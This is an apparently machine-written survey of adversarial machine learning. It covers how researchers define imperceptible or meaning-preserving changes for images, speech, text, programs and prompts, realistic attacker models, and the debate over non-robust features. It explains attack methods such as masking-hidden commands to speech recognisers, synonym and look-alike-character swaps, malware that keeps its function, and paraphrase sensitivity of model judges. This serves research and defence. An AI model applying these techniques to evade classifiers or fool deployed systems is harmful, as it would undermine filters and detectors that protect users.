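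Even people with similar training and unlimited time may disagree. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of digits that networks could not clearly classify or classified differently from one another, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They collected 116,715 judgements of 19,943 images from 246 people, who disagreed about more than half of the images.

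Some of this disagreement must come from guessing, but some reflects lasting differences between people. When the researchers adjusted a network to one participant's earlier answers, it predicted that person's other answers about 5 percentage points better than a network fitted to the whole group. Accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 participants.

Wei and colleagues also used these personal networks to make digits that two particular people should read differently. In a test with 18 pairs of participants, the two people chose different digits from the intended two only about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier pictures. When they did, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 points more often. These are small gains from a few hundred answers per person, so nobody can yet reliably design a picture that one chosen person reads as a 3 and another as a 7.

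People disagree about pictures like these, and a single correct label hides that. If a threat model requires one label, researchers have to discard the picture or use the majority's answer. Instead of using a single label, they can record how people's answers divide. After one network was trained on the group's answers, its uncertainty about each picture tracked people's disagreement fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74, up from 0.08 before that training.

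## Sameness in text, sound and software

Norm balls work well for pictures because an attacker can change thousands of values by a tiny amount each. Sound recordings allow this too, but text and software don't. An attacker can't change each word of a sentence by 1%, and a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Researchers have had to work out separately for each kind of input what "the same" should mean.

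### Hiding noise under speech

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, so an attacker can use a norm to limit the size of changes to it. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018 and made a speech recogniser output sentences they chose, but listeners could hear the added noise.

Hearing has a well-studied property that suggests a better limit. In *masking*, a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 files are small partly because the format discards sounds that others mask. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of hearing model to conceal changes to speech. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, then used masking in place of a norm:

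1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second, and measure how loud each frequency is in each window.
2. Find the *maskers*, which are frequencies louder than their neighbours and loud enough to hear in silence.
3. Estimate how much sound each masker hides around it. Together with the quietest level people can hear in silence, this gives a *masking threshold* for every frequency.
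4. Search for a perturbation that produces the chosen sentence, with a penalty wherever it rises above the threshold.

The penalty is the average over frequencies of

max(0, loudness of the perturbation − masking threshold)

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels there incurs no penalty, and one of 46 incurs a penalty of 6. The search starts inside a small infinity-norm ball, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold, and later drops the norm limit. The allowed change therefore depends on the recording, and a loud passage can mask a larger perturbation than a pause can.

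The attack produced the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings. Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple checks, and gave each person one of three listening tests:

| Question | Clean recording | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two is more natural? (chose the clean one over the attack) | – | 66% | 82% |
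| Are these two identical? (answered yes, when one was clean) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

People who heard one recording at a time reported noise about as often for the masked attack as for clean speech. When they could compare the two directly, they did somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing, so calling the attack "imperceptible" is a slight exaggeration.

The result also holds only for files that go straight into the recogniser. The attack needed much larger changes to work despite simulated room echo. Listeners then heard noise in 83% of the altered recordings and 6% of the clean ones, and the attack worked about half the time. In the first study, listeners had heard noise in more of the clean recordings (19%), probably because there were no obviously noisy ones for contrast.

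### Swapping in synonyms

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different pieces of text are always distinguishable. Researchers who attack text classifiers therefore usually try to preserve meaning instead of appearance, most often by replacing words with synonyms.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that finds the words that most affect a classifier's prediction and replaces them one at a time until the prediction changes. Two filters are meant to preserve the text's meaning. One represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for synonyms, and rejects a replacement if its list is too far from the original word's. The other compares whole sentences in the same way. These filters serve the same purpose for text as LPIPS does for images, and they too need a threshold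 that someone has to choose.

In the original evaluation, two people judged whether each altered sentence was similar to its source. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words match. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They think an attack should score at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals, and people correctly told altered sentences from real ones 69% of the time.

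Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the filters. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for sentences at 0.98, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4. But across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 95% of texts to only 5% to 15%.

Most of the apparent weakness of these classifiers therefore came from a loose definition of "synonym". It had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack's search did slightly better when both attacks used the same filters.

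In a larger study, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people short reviews altered by nine attacks, mixed with untouched ones:

| | Untouched reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the original label (positive or negative) | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| People suspected that a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |

In the paper, people gave 28% of the altered texts a different label, but they also did this for 11% of the untouched ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. For two of the attacks, people gave the original label only 55% of the time, little better than chance, while for the best attack they gave it 87.5% of the time. The researchers chose the texts to cover a range of perturbation sizes evenly, so the averages don't show what a typical attack produces.

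The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether people gave a text its original label. A limit on how many words may change, the textual version of a 0-norm budget, therefore does little to keep the correct label the same, since a single word such as "not" can change it. An automatic grammar checker was also a poor substitute for human readers. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%.

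A search for sentences where a synonym swap changes the model's answer may also find sentences where the swap matters to people. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged a review's sentiment to be the same after a synonym swap 85% of the time for ordinary sentences, but only 71% of the time for sentences that an attack had constructed to make the swap flip the model's answer. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found among a robust model's errors suggest a similar effect.

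Replacing a word with even a perfect synonym can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's, where the correct label changes when "wherefore" replaces "why".

### Letters that look alike

Changes to text are usually visible, but some characters look the same on screen even though computers store them as different numbers, called *code points*. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) gives the example of the Latin letter "e" and a Cyrillic letter with the same shape. The Latin letter has code point 101 and the Cyrillic one has 1,077, while "f", which looks clearly different from "e", has 102. The numerical distance between code points is therefore no guide to how similar the characters look.

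When a Cyrillic letter replaces its Latin look-alike in an English word, a model receives a word it has probably never seen. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) describes attacks that fooled various language systems with look-alike letters, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder or delete what appears on screen. According to *Data interference* (2025), look-alikes can disrupt translation programs and hate-speech detectors.

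Human perception works well as the standard here because readers of the two versions see the same words. The problem comes from the encoding, which preserves a difference they cannot see, and a program can often remove that difference before the model receives the text. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) explains that the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters. A program can use this list to convert all the characters in a look-alike group to the same one.

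Unlike just-noticeable differences, a list of look-alike characters sorts inputs into groups. Using it still takes some care, because Russian text needs its Cyrillic letters and some look-alikes differ slightly when seen side by side.

### Programs that still do the same thing

For programs, the usual rule is that the altered version must still do what the original did, because an attacker disguising a harmful app needs it to keep working. Looking the same is neither necessary nor sufficient, since two versions with almost no code in common can behave identically, and changing one character can make a program behave quite differently.

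Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that anyone designing such an attack should specify: which edits are available, what behaviour must survive, whether the result must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and which automatic clean-up steps it must withstand. They wrote the second condition as a set of tests. If *z* is the original program and *z*′ the altered one, the two count as equivalent when

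result of test τ on *z* = result of test τ on *z*′, for every test τ in the chosen set

Researchers use tests to compare programs because no procedure can decide, for every pair, whether the two always behave alike. Tests give a definite answer, but only about the situations they cover. Two programs could pass a thousand tests and differ on the next input. Identical behaviour is a much clearer standard than "looks the same to a person", but nobody can check it completely in every case.

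This rule does not depend on how small a change is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a classifier that receives a list of the permissions, web addresses and other components in an app. An attacker cannot simply add one entry to the list, because the code that adds it needs supporting code, which may add other entries. Their attack copied working pieces of harmless apps into harmful ones and deleted nothing, to preserve the harmful apps' original functions. It usually took a few minutes per app.

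People remain involved only through the plausibility condition, and researchers disagree about whether to keep it. *DroidBreaker* (2026) requires an altered app to keep its behaviour but not to be plausible, partly because earlier work had never tested plausibility empirically.

### Rewording a prompt

The problem of meaning also arises in ordinary use of language models, with no attacker involved. Different users ask for the same thing in different words, and a reliable model should give them equivalent answers.

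Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. The language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers kept a paraphrase only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for exactly the same information, and a second model found that each version implied the other. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

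Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were less stable. On one dataset, a small model had the same accuracy by majority vote over the different wordings as on the original questions. Its outcome still changed on 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others.

Some of these changes matter more than others. The researchers sorted answers to the factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The same small model got only 1.1% of one set right in the original wording, but its outcome changed on 21.8%, so almost all of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's majority outcome differed from its original outcome on only 3% of questions, though 15% produced at least two different outcomes across the wordings.

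Faulty paraphrases could explain part of that 15%. If each question had five paraphrases and 4% of paraphrases changed the question, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. But Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks by several model judges left their conclusions unchanged.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that differed in wording and format, such as lettered or numbered options. On one multiple-choice test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a conventional automatic score, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Gemma-2 had mostly been giving the right answer in a form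 that the automatic score did not count.

Their results are compatible with those of Faghih and colleagues, because average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. When people checked a sample of answers, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied for the rest.

### When the judge is a model

Scoring with a language model removes one kind of sensitivity but may add another, because the judge also works from a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models reworded versions of the instructions for judging answers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 when models received identical instructions twice or more. With reworded instructions, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, although the paper's text gives 0.24.

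Unusually, the researchers also measured the human standard. Ten freelancers who worked from the same reworded instructions scored 0.80 for consistency. Another group rated how far pairs of instructions described the same task, and gave an average of 76 out of 100, so people did not regard the rewordings as perfectly equivalent. For example, one instruction uses the word "understandable" where its supposed paraphrase has "clear and easy to comprehend", and a dense but intelligible reply fits only the first description. The freelancers faced these differences too, and were still much more consistent than the models.

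A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. To account for this, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judge models each instruction twice in identical wording and also in two different wordings. They then subtracted the disagreement under identical wording from the disagreement under different wordings. Rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on tasks with only two possible answers. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its coherence rating 92% of the time under identical instructions and 74% under reworded ones.

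A benchmark can score a faulty paraphrase as a model's error, as an earlier version of this one did. One of its instructions accidentally reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a judge that followed both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the test. They acknowledge that nobody has independently rated whether the new instructions are equivalent, but they print all 20 so that readers can check.

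Other researchers have tried to remove such pairs in advance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with survey respondents, kept 89 of 108 pairs of questions. It excluded pairs that replaced "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary", since someone can reasonably agree with one version and not the other. In *AlienBench* (2026), one of five rewordings of a request to invent an alien creature says that the creature "evolved", which adds information that might properly change the answer. One model's average novelty score ranged from 5.2 to 8.0 across the wordings. Added information is unlikely to explain the whole range, because the score also rose to 7.4 when the request merely asked the model to "picture" an organism.

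Strictly screened paraphrases do not always change a model's behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models what to protect first, for example a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour when both are out in the rain. Two model judges had to approve each paraphrase on four criteria. Across 262 prompts, the paraphrases did not, on average, reliably shift the choices of any of the four models tested.

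Language models can also make invariance errors, such as ignoring an added "not". Some tests check for these errors by including edits that reverse the meaning. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes such a test for political statements. Larger models handled rewording better but still had trouble with reversals.

### Who decides, and at what cost

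| Input | What has to stay the same | Who or what decides | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Appearance or label | People, usually replaced by a norm or a network | Almost nothing for a norm, about 4p for one person's rating in SCOOTER |
| Sound | What a listener hears | A model of hearing, confirmed by listening tests | A short calculation per recording |
| Characters | Shape on screen | A published list | A lookup |
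| Sentences and prompts | Meaning, as far as the task depends on it | People, usually replaced by similarity scores or language models | About 20p per text for people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, far less for a model |
| Programs | Behaviour | A set of tests | Computer time, plus the work of writing the tests |

Checks are easy to run and reliable for characters, and nearly so for sound, because other people had already worked out the standard in detail. Engineers modelled masking to compress music, and the Unicode Consortium listed easily confused characters to combat fake web addresses and similar tricks, but nobody has an equivalent model of meaning.

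The usual substitute for human judgement of meaning is now a language model, which makes some of these studies partly circular. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues, helped to decide which were equivalent, and was one of the 13 models they tested. The second model and the human reviewers provided some independent control. Without them, the decision that two questions are the same would rest on a model whose answer may depend on how the researchers phrase the request.

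## Whether real attackers need to be invisible

For software, researchers based the rule for sameness on the attacker's need for a harmful app to keep working, whatever its code looks like. For pictures, most researchers started with changes too small to notice and assumed that attackers would want to make them. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that used practically the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random picture, may change it within a norm ball, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. Many of these papers gave security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a real system that way.

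### Five limits on an attacker

They sorted attackers by whether they have to start from a particular input and by what has to be true of the result:

- **Indistinguishable change:** The attacker has to alter a given input so that a person cannot tell the result from the original.
- **Content-preserving change:** The attacker starts from a given input but may change it in any way that keeps the content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that match past an automatic copyright filter. Cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen will do, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and tolerate anything that doesn't spoil the fight.
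- **Non-suspicious input:** The attacker may make any input that a person would take for a real one. A voicemail or television advertisement, for example, could carry a hidden order for a voice assistant to buy something.
- **Content-constrained input:** The attacker may make any input that delivers certain content. A spammer needs the advertisement to reach the reader, but can word it in any way or draw it from scratch as a picture.
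- **No limit:** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can hold anything up to the camera.

The voice assistant belongs in its category only under two extra assumptions. Someone has to be in the room and listening, or the attacker has no reason to disguise the command. The device also has to obey without answering aloud, since a spoken confirmation would reveal even a perfectly hidden command.

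Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes people can't perceive, and by July 2018 they had found no convincing case. They agree that a less noticeable attack is often better for the attacker, because it's easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still try a visible one, or start from a different input.

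### Knocking over the stop sign

The usual motivating example was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both work in any light and from any angle, and require no knowledge of machine learning. A subtle perturbation takes expertise and may fail on the car's actual model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

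Their other examples fail because a person checks the result. A driver who wants a traffic camera to misread a number plate has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who gets the ticket by mistake can contest it. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat both the reviewer and the software. A cheque altered so that only a machine reads a larger amount won't get past a bank teller who looks at it.

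An attacker may not need to alter an input at all. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it raises the error rate on unaltered inputs. In Redgrave and Czajka's CIFAR-10 results, that rate rose from 6.4% to 16.1%, so an attacker would need about six pictures on average instead of sixteen.

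Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part and added a section saying so. He argues that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The choice of model then depends on how often an attacker is present. For one defended model in the paper, the break-even point is 7.1%. The defence is worth its extra errors on ordinary inputs only if attackers are present at least that often and use the assumed kind of attack. The same calculation for Redgrave and Czajka's two networks, with a budget of 8/255, gives about 18%.

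### Hiding advertisements from an ad blocker

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) soon gave a counterexample in *AdVersarial*, a study of ad blockers, which hide advertisements on web pages. Most ad blockers use lists of addresses and page code, and publishers keep changing their code to get round them. Newer *perceptual* ad blockers run an image classifier on what appears on the screen. Tramèr and colleagues call this "a perfect example" of a threat that fits the usual rules.

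An ad network has to show the advertisement its customer paid for, so its starting point is fixed and it can't keep trying different advertisements until one gets through. The blocker runs on the user's own computer, so the network can download a copy and study its classifier. The publisher also doesn't want to put readers off with pages that look damaged.

The attacks worked on all seven visual classifiers in the study. Changes of 2/255 to 4/255 per pixel defeated the three that examine one frame of a page at a time. For a classifier that looks at the whole page, the researchers made a small pattern, repeated it across the page and made it 99% transparent. The pattern hid every advertisement from the classifier in 20 screenshots from news sites that they had not used to make it, and readers could still click on everything underneath.

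One of the older classifiers recognised the standard advertising logo by shrinking it and recording which pixels were brighter than average. Small pixel changes don't affect that method. The researchers defeated it by adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo, which still looked the same on the page.

Even so, attacks on ad blockers do not strictly need to be invisible. Readers never see the unaltered page, so a change only has to look as if it belongs there. One of the attacks adds a plainly visible footer that the blocker mistakes for an advertisement. If the blocker hides the footer, the publisher knows the visitor is using an ad blocker. The footer worked on 19 of 20 pages. Publishers will also put up with some damage to their pages. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Facebook hid fake advertising labels in ordinary posts to make pages malfunction for people with ad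 blockers.

In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this is a content-preserving change by an attacker with a strong preference for subtlety. Their narrow claim still holds, that no real attacker *has* to make the changed input indistinguishable from the original. But it is harder to argue that the usual rules resemble no real threat, because this attacker has a fixed starting point, full knowledge of the model and good reason to keep changes small.

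The changes to ballots that Kamal and colleagues studied come even closer to having to be invisible, because a voter who notices strange marks in a blank bubble may report them. But voters have no clean ballot to compare theirs with, so the marks only need to pass for ordinary printing.

### Cloaks for artists

Sometimes the person who alters the picture is the one seeking protection. With about 20 of an artist's pictures and 20 minutes on a home computer, someone can train an image generator to copy that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, built a program that artists can run on a picture before posting it:

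1. Choose a style unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's, and use an image generator to make a version of the picture in that style.
2. Search for a change to the original that makes a generator's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into lists of numbers, give it nearly the same list as the restyled version.
3. Add a penalty if the change exceeds a budget *p*, measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS.

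With Φ for the encoder, *x* for the original, *x*ₛ for the restyled version and *r* for the change, the search minimises

‖Φ(*x*ₛ) − Φ(*x* + *r*)‖² + α × max(0, LPIPS(*x*, *x* + *r*) − *p*)

where α sets the weight of the penalty. A generator trained on these "cloaked" pictures learns a mixture of the artist's style and the other one.

Artists who cloak their pictures with Glaze don't need to hide the cloak. Shan and colleagues assume that the copier knows about Glaze and will try to undo it, so the cloak has to be hard to remove. It also must not spoil the picture. To find out how much change artists would accept, they showed 1,156 of them pairs of original and cloaked pictures and asked whether they would post the cloaked one. At a budget of 0.05, more than 92% were willing. At 0.2, where the cloak is clearly visible, 32.8% still were. Over 80% of artists said they already used watermarks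 or reduced the resolution of what they posted, which does more visible damage than cloaking.

These figures may overstate what artists in general would tolerate, because the researchers recruited through professional networks that were already campaigning against AI copying. They also surveyed artists, not the people who buy or look at the art. Making the cloak more visible added little protection. Artists judged the protection successful in 93.3% of cases at 0.05 and 96.1% at 0.2, compared with 4.6% for pictures without a cloak.

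A perceptual budget still suits Glaze well because it represents how much damage the picture's owner will accept. It doesn't have to mark the point where people start to notice. Timing is the harder problem, because an artist has to post the picture first and cannot update the cloak on a copy that someone has already downloaded. An ad network, by contrast, can study the blocker before preparing its attack. In the 2023 tests, protection stayed above 85% when copiers added noise, compressed the pictures or retrained the encoder, but Shan and colleagues did not expect Glaze to withstand future methods indefinitely.

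### The attacker in official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidelines on attacks against AI, which NIST describes as voluntary. In the current taxonomy, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker of a predictive model has three main attributes:

- **Goal:** to disrupt the service, to make the model give wrong answers, or to extract private information.
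- **Capabilities:** the kinds of access the attacker has, such as control of some training data, the ability to alter inputs, or permission to send queries.
- **Knowledge:** anything from full details of the model to almost none.

This classification does not depend on whether an attack is visible. NIST describes adversarial examples as "often remaining stealthy and imperceptible", and "often" leaves room for visible ones. However, a passage on images treats a small change as if it were necessary to keep the label, and says that perturbations must be "so small that a human correctly recognizes the images".

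Most of the real attacks that NIST describes were crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. One man used wigs to get fake driving licences accepted as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of a computed perturbation.

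These cases fit Gilmer and colleagues' account, but they are a biased sample because nobody can report an attack that went unnoticed. The 4,600 phishing cases were ones where the detector had low confidence, so they would not include an attack that it misclassified with high confidence.

### Reasons that do not depend on an attacker

Researchers can also study small perturbations without expecting anyone to use them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists testing the worst case among the reasons to do so, alongside security. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, whose worst-case behaviour matters even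 if nobody wants to cause a crash.

This reply avoids the objection that attackers have easier methods, but it doesn't justify a norm ball in particular. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker fails, that is strong evidence against failures from "*any* unforeseen randomness". That holds only for random changes the attacker was also allowed to make, and fog and fallen signs are well outside the usual ball.

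The other motive is to measure progress towards human-level ability. A model can match people's accuracy on ordinary pictures and then drop to chance after changes that would not confuse a person. Small changes are useful here because we can be most confident that they don't alter the label a person would give. A failure on them is therefore clear evidence that the model and people classify pictures differently, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

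Norm balls also let researchers make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Carlini and colleagues value them for this, though they call them "highly limited" as models of real threats. They add that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That follows if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, as the boxing pirate can, but not if the attacker can only put stickers on a sign and can't control individual pixels in the car's camera.

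A precise definition has not made measurements of robustness reliable, either. According to Gilmer and colleagues, attacks had shown by 2018 that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported.

### Whether the clean problem leads anywhere

Goodfellow and colleagues meant the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped that solving it would help with others. Gilmer and colleagues tested this hope on the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the strokes, so the digits stayed easy to read. The network misclassified all of them. In a second test, they drew a random line across each digit and typically needed six tries to fool the network.

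They were not surprised, because the network had never trained on such large changes, and a ball big enough to include them would also include other digits. Tramèr and colleagues likewise expect that if an ad blocker's developer trains it against one kind of perturbation, publishers will switch to another.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) goes further and argues that the limit on perturbations has misled the field. Automated systems process millions of pictures with nobody watching, so Borji sees "no point in assuming imperceptibility". He thinks the narrow goal has kept researchers adjusting existing kinds of network when they should be looking for new ones. He would plot a model's accuracy against the size of the change, up to clearly visible changes, and also test rotation, blur, shadow and partly hidden objects. He defines an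 adversarial example more broadly, as any change that keeps the human label and makes the model wrong. This definition is closer to what users want, but it requires the human oracle again, which researchers had adopted the norm ball to avoid. Borji presents his diagnosis as a personal view, and it is hard to know whether better kinds of network would have appeared sooner without the norm ball.

The lack of transfer is a serious objection to any claim that norm-ball training makes a system secure, but it matters less if the aim is to understand how networks process images. Croce and colleagues found that norm-ball training made CLIP's similarity judgements agree more closely with people's. Gaziv and colleagues used a network trained this way to find image changes that make people see a different animal. Neither result involves an attacker, and both came from checking robust networks against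 people instead of against the norm ball.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude from this distinction that researchers who claim to improve security should name at least one real system and describe what its attackers can do. They say researchers with another purpose should state it and choose a test to match.

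## Whether the training data contain the human standard

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network that changes its answer after an invisible change to a picture may have learned its training labels very well. Photographs contain patterns that people can't see, or ignore, but that do predict the label, and ordinary training encourages a network to use them. Learning the labels people give to pictures therefore may not teach a network people's idea of sameness.

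### Useful features and robust features

Their definitions cover tasks with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A *feature* is any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry something looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

- **Useful feature:** the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least ρ, for some ρ above 0. The feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
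- **Robust feature:** the average of [ min over allowed changes *r* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *r*) ] is at least γ, for some γ above 0. The feature still tends to have the right sign after the worst allowed change.
- **Useful, non-robust feature:** the first average is above 0, but the second is below 0.

Suppose an attacker can lower *y* · *f*(*x*) by 0.5 on every picture. If the product averages 0.8 for a feature, it falls to 0.3, and the feature still helps predict the label. If it averages 0.2, it falls to −0.3, and the feature tends to indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training uses both features, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the labels of unaltered pictures.

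### Filtering the training pictures

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training pictures should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can edit features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as a filter:

1. Take a training picture *x* and record the network's activations in the last layer before its answer.
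2. Start from another training picture, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels until the network's activations nearly match those for *x*.
3. Give the result the label of *x*.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the results in the ordinary way.

The new pictures keep what the robust network uses. Other patterns no longer predict the label, because they come from a picture chosen without regard to it. As a control, the researchers also used an ordinary network as the filter. They tested every network on the normal test pictures:

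| Training | Unaltered | 2-norm changes up to 0.25 | 2-norm changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never trained on an attack, yet it withstood the smaller changes on almost half of the pictures. Its training method was the same as in the first row, so the difference must come from the data. The filtered pictures in the last row looked more like the random starting picture than like *x*, so most of their labels would have seemed wrong to a person. The network trained on them still named 87.7% of normal photographs correctly.

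### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment made wrong-looking labels its whole point. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every training picture so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen label, and then made that label the official one. In one version they chose the label at random. In the other they moved each class to the next on the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The 2-norm budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which has larger pictures and groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine broad classes:

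| Training pictures and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who studied the pictures in the last row would learn that cats are called "deer" and get every test picture wrong. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, although nothing people could see in its training pictures supported the correct answers.

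Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that changing a photograph of a cat until a network classifies it as "deer" adds faint patterns that also occur in real photographs of deer. The new network correctly learns to associate those patterns with the label "deer". If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, training on them would not have helped the new network recognize deer.

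The same idea could explain why altered pictures often fool networks that the attacker has never seen, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar non-robust features. To test this, the researchers built next-class pictures with one type of network and trained five types on them. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the types that learned most from these pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, accepts that these features are useful for prediction and suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight is not sharp enough or because people cannot grasp patterns spread over a whole picture.

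### Perturbations that are plain errors

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper and a reply from the original team. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), concerns the version with random labels. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels have no connection with this feature, but a perturbation towards "cat" can raise it by 0.1. The feature then slightly predicts the new labels, and a network can learn from it. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from faint traces of features that people do use.

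Goh trained a simple classifier on robust features alone. When trained with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, well above guessing, but it reached only 6.8% with next-class labels because the robust features still matched the original class. The 43.7% result with next-class labels is therefore much better evidence that non-robust features are predictive than the 63.3% result with random labels. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

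Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that contain no useful features at all. The attack pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten others, trained on the same data, at the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations, using an infinity-norm budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Gives a new network the same wrong label | Test accuracy after next-class training |
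|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
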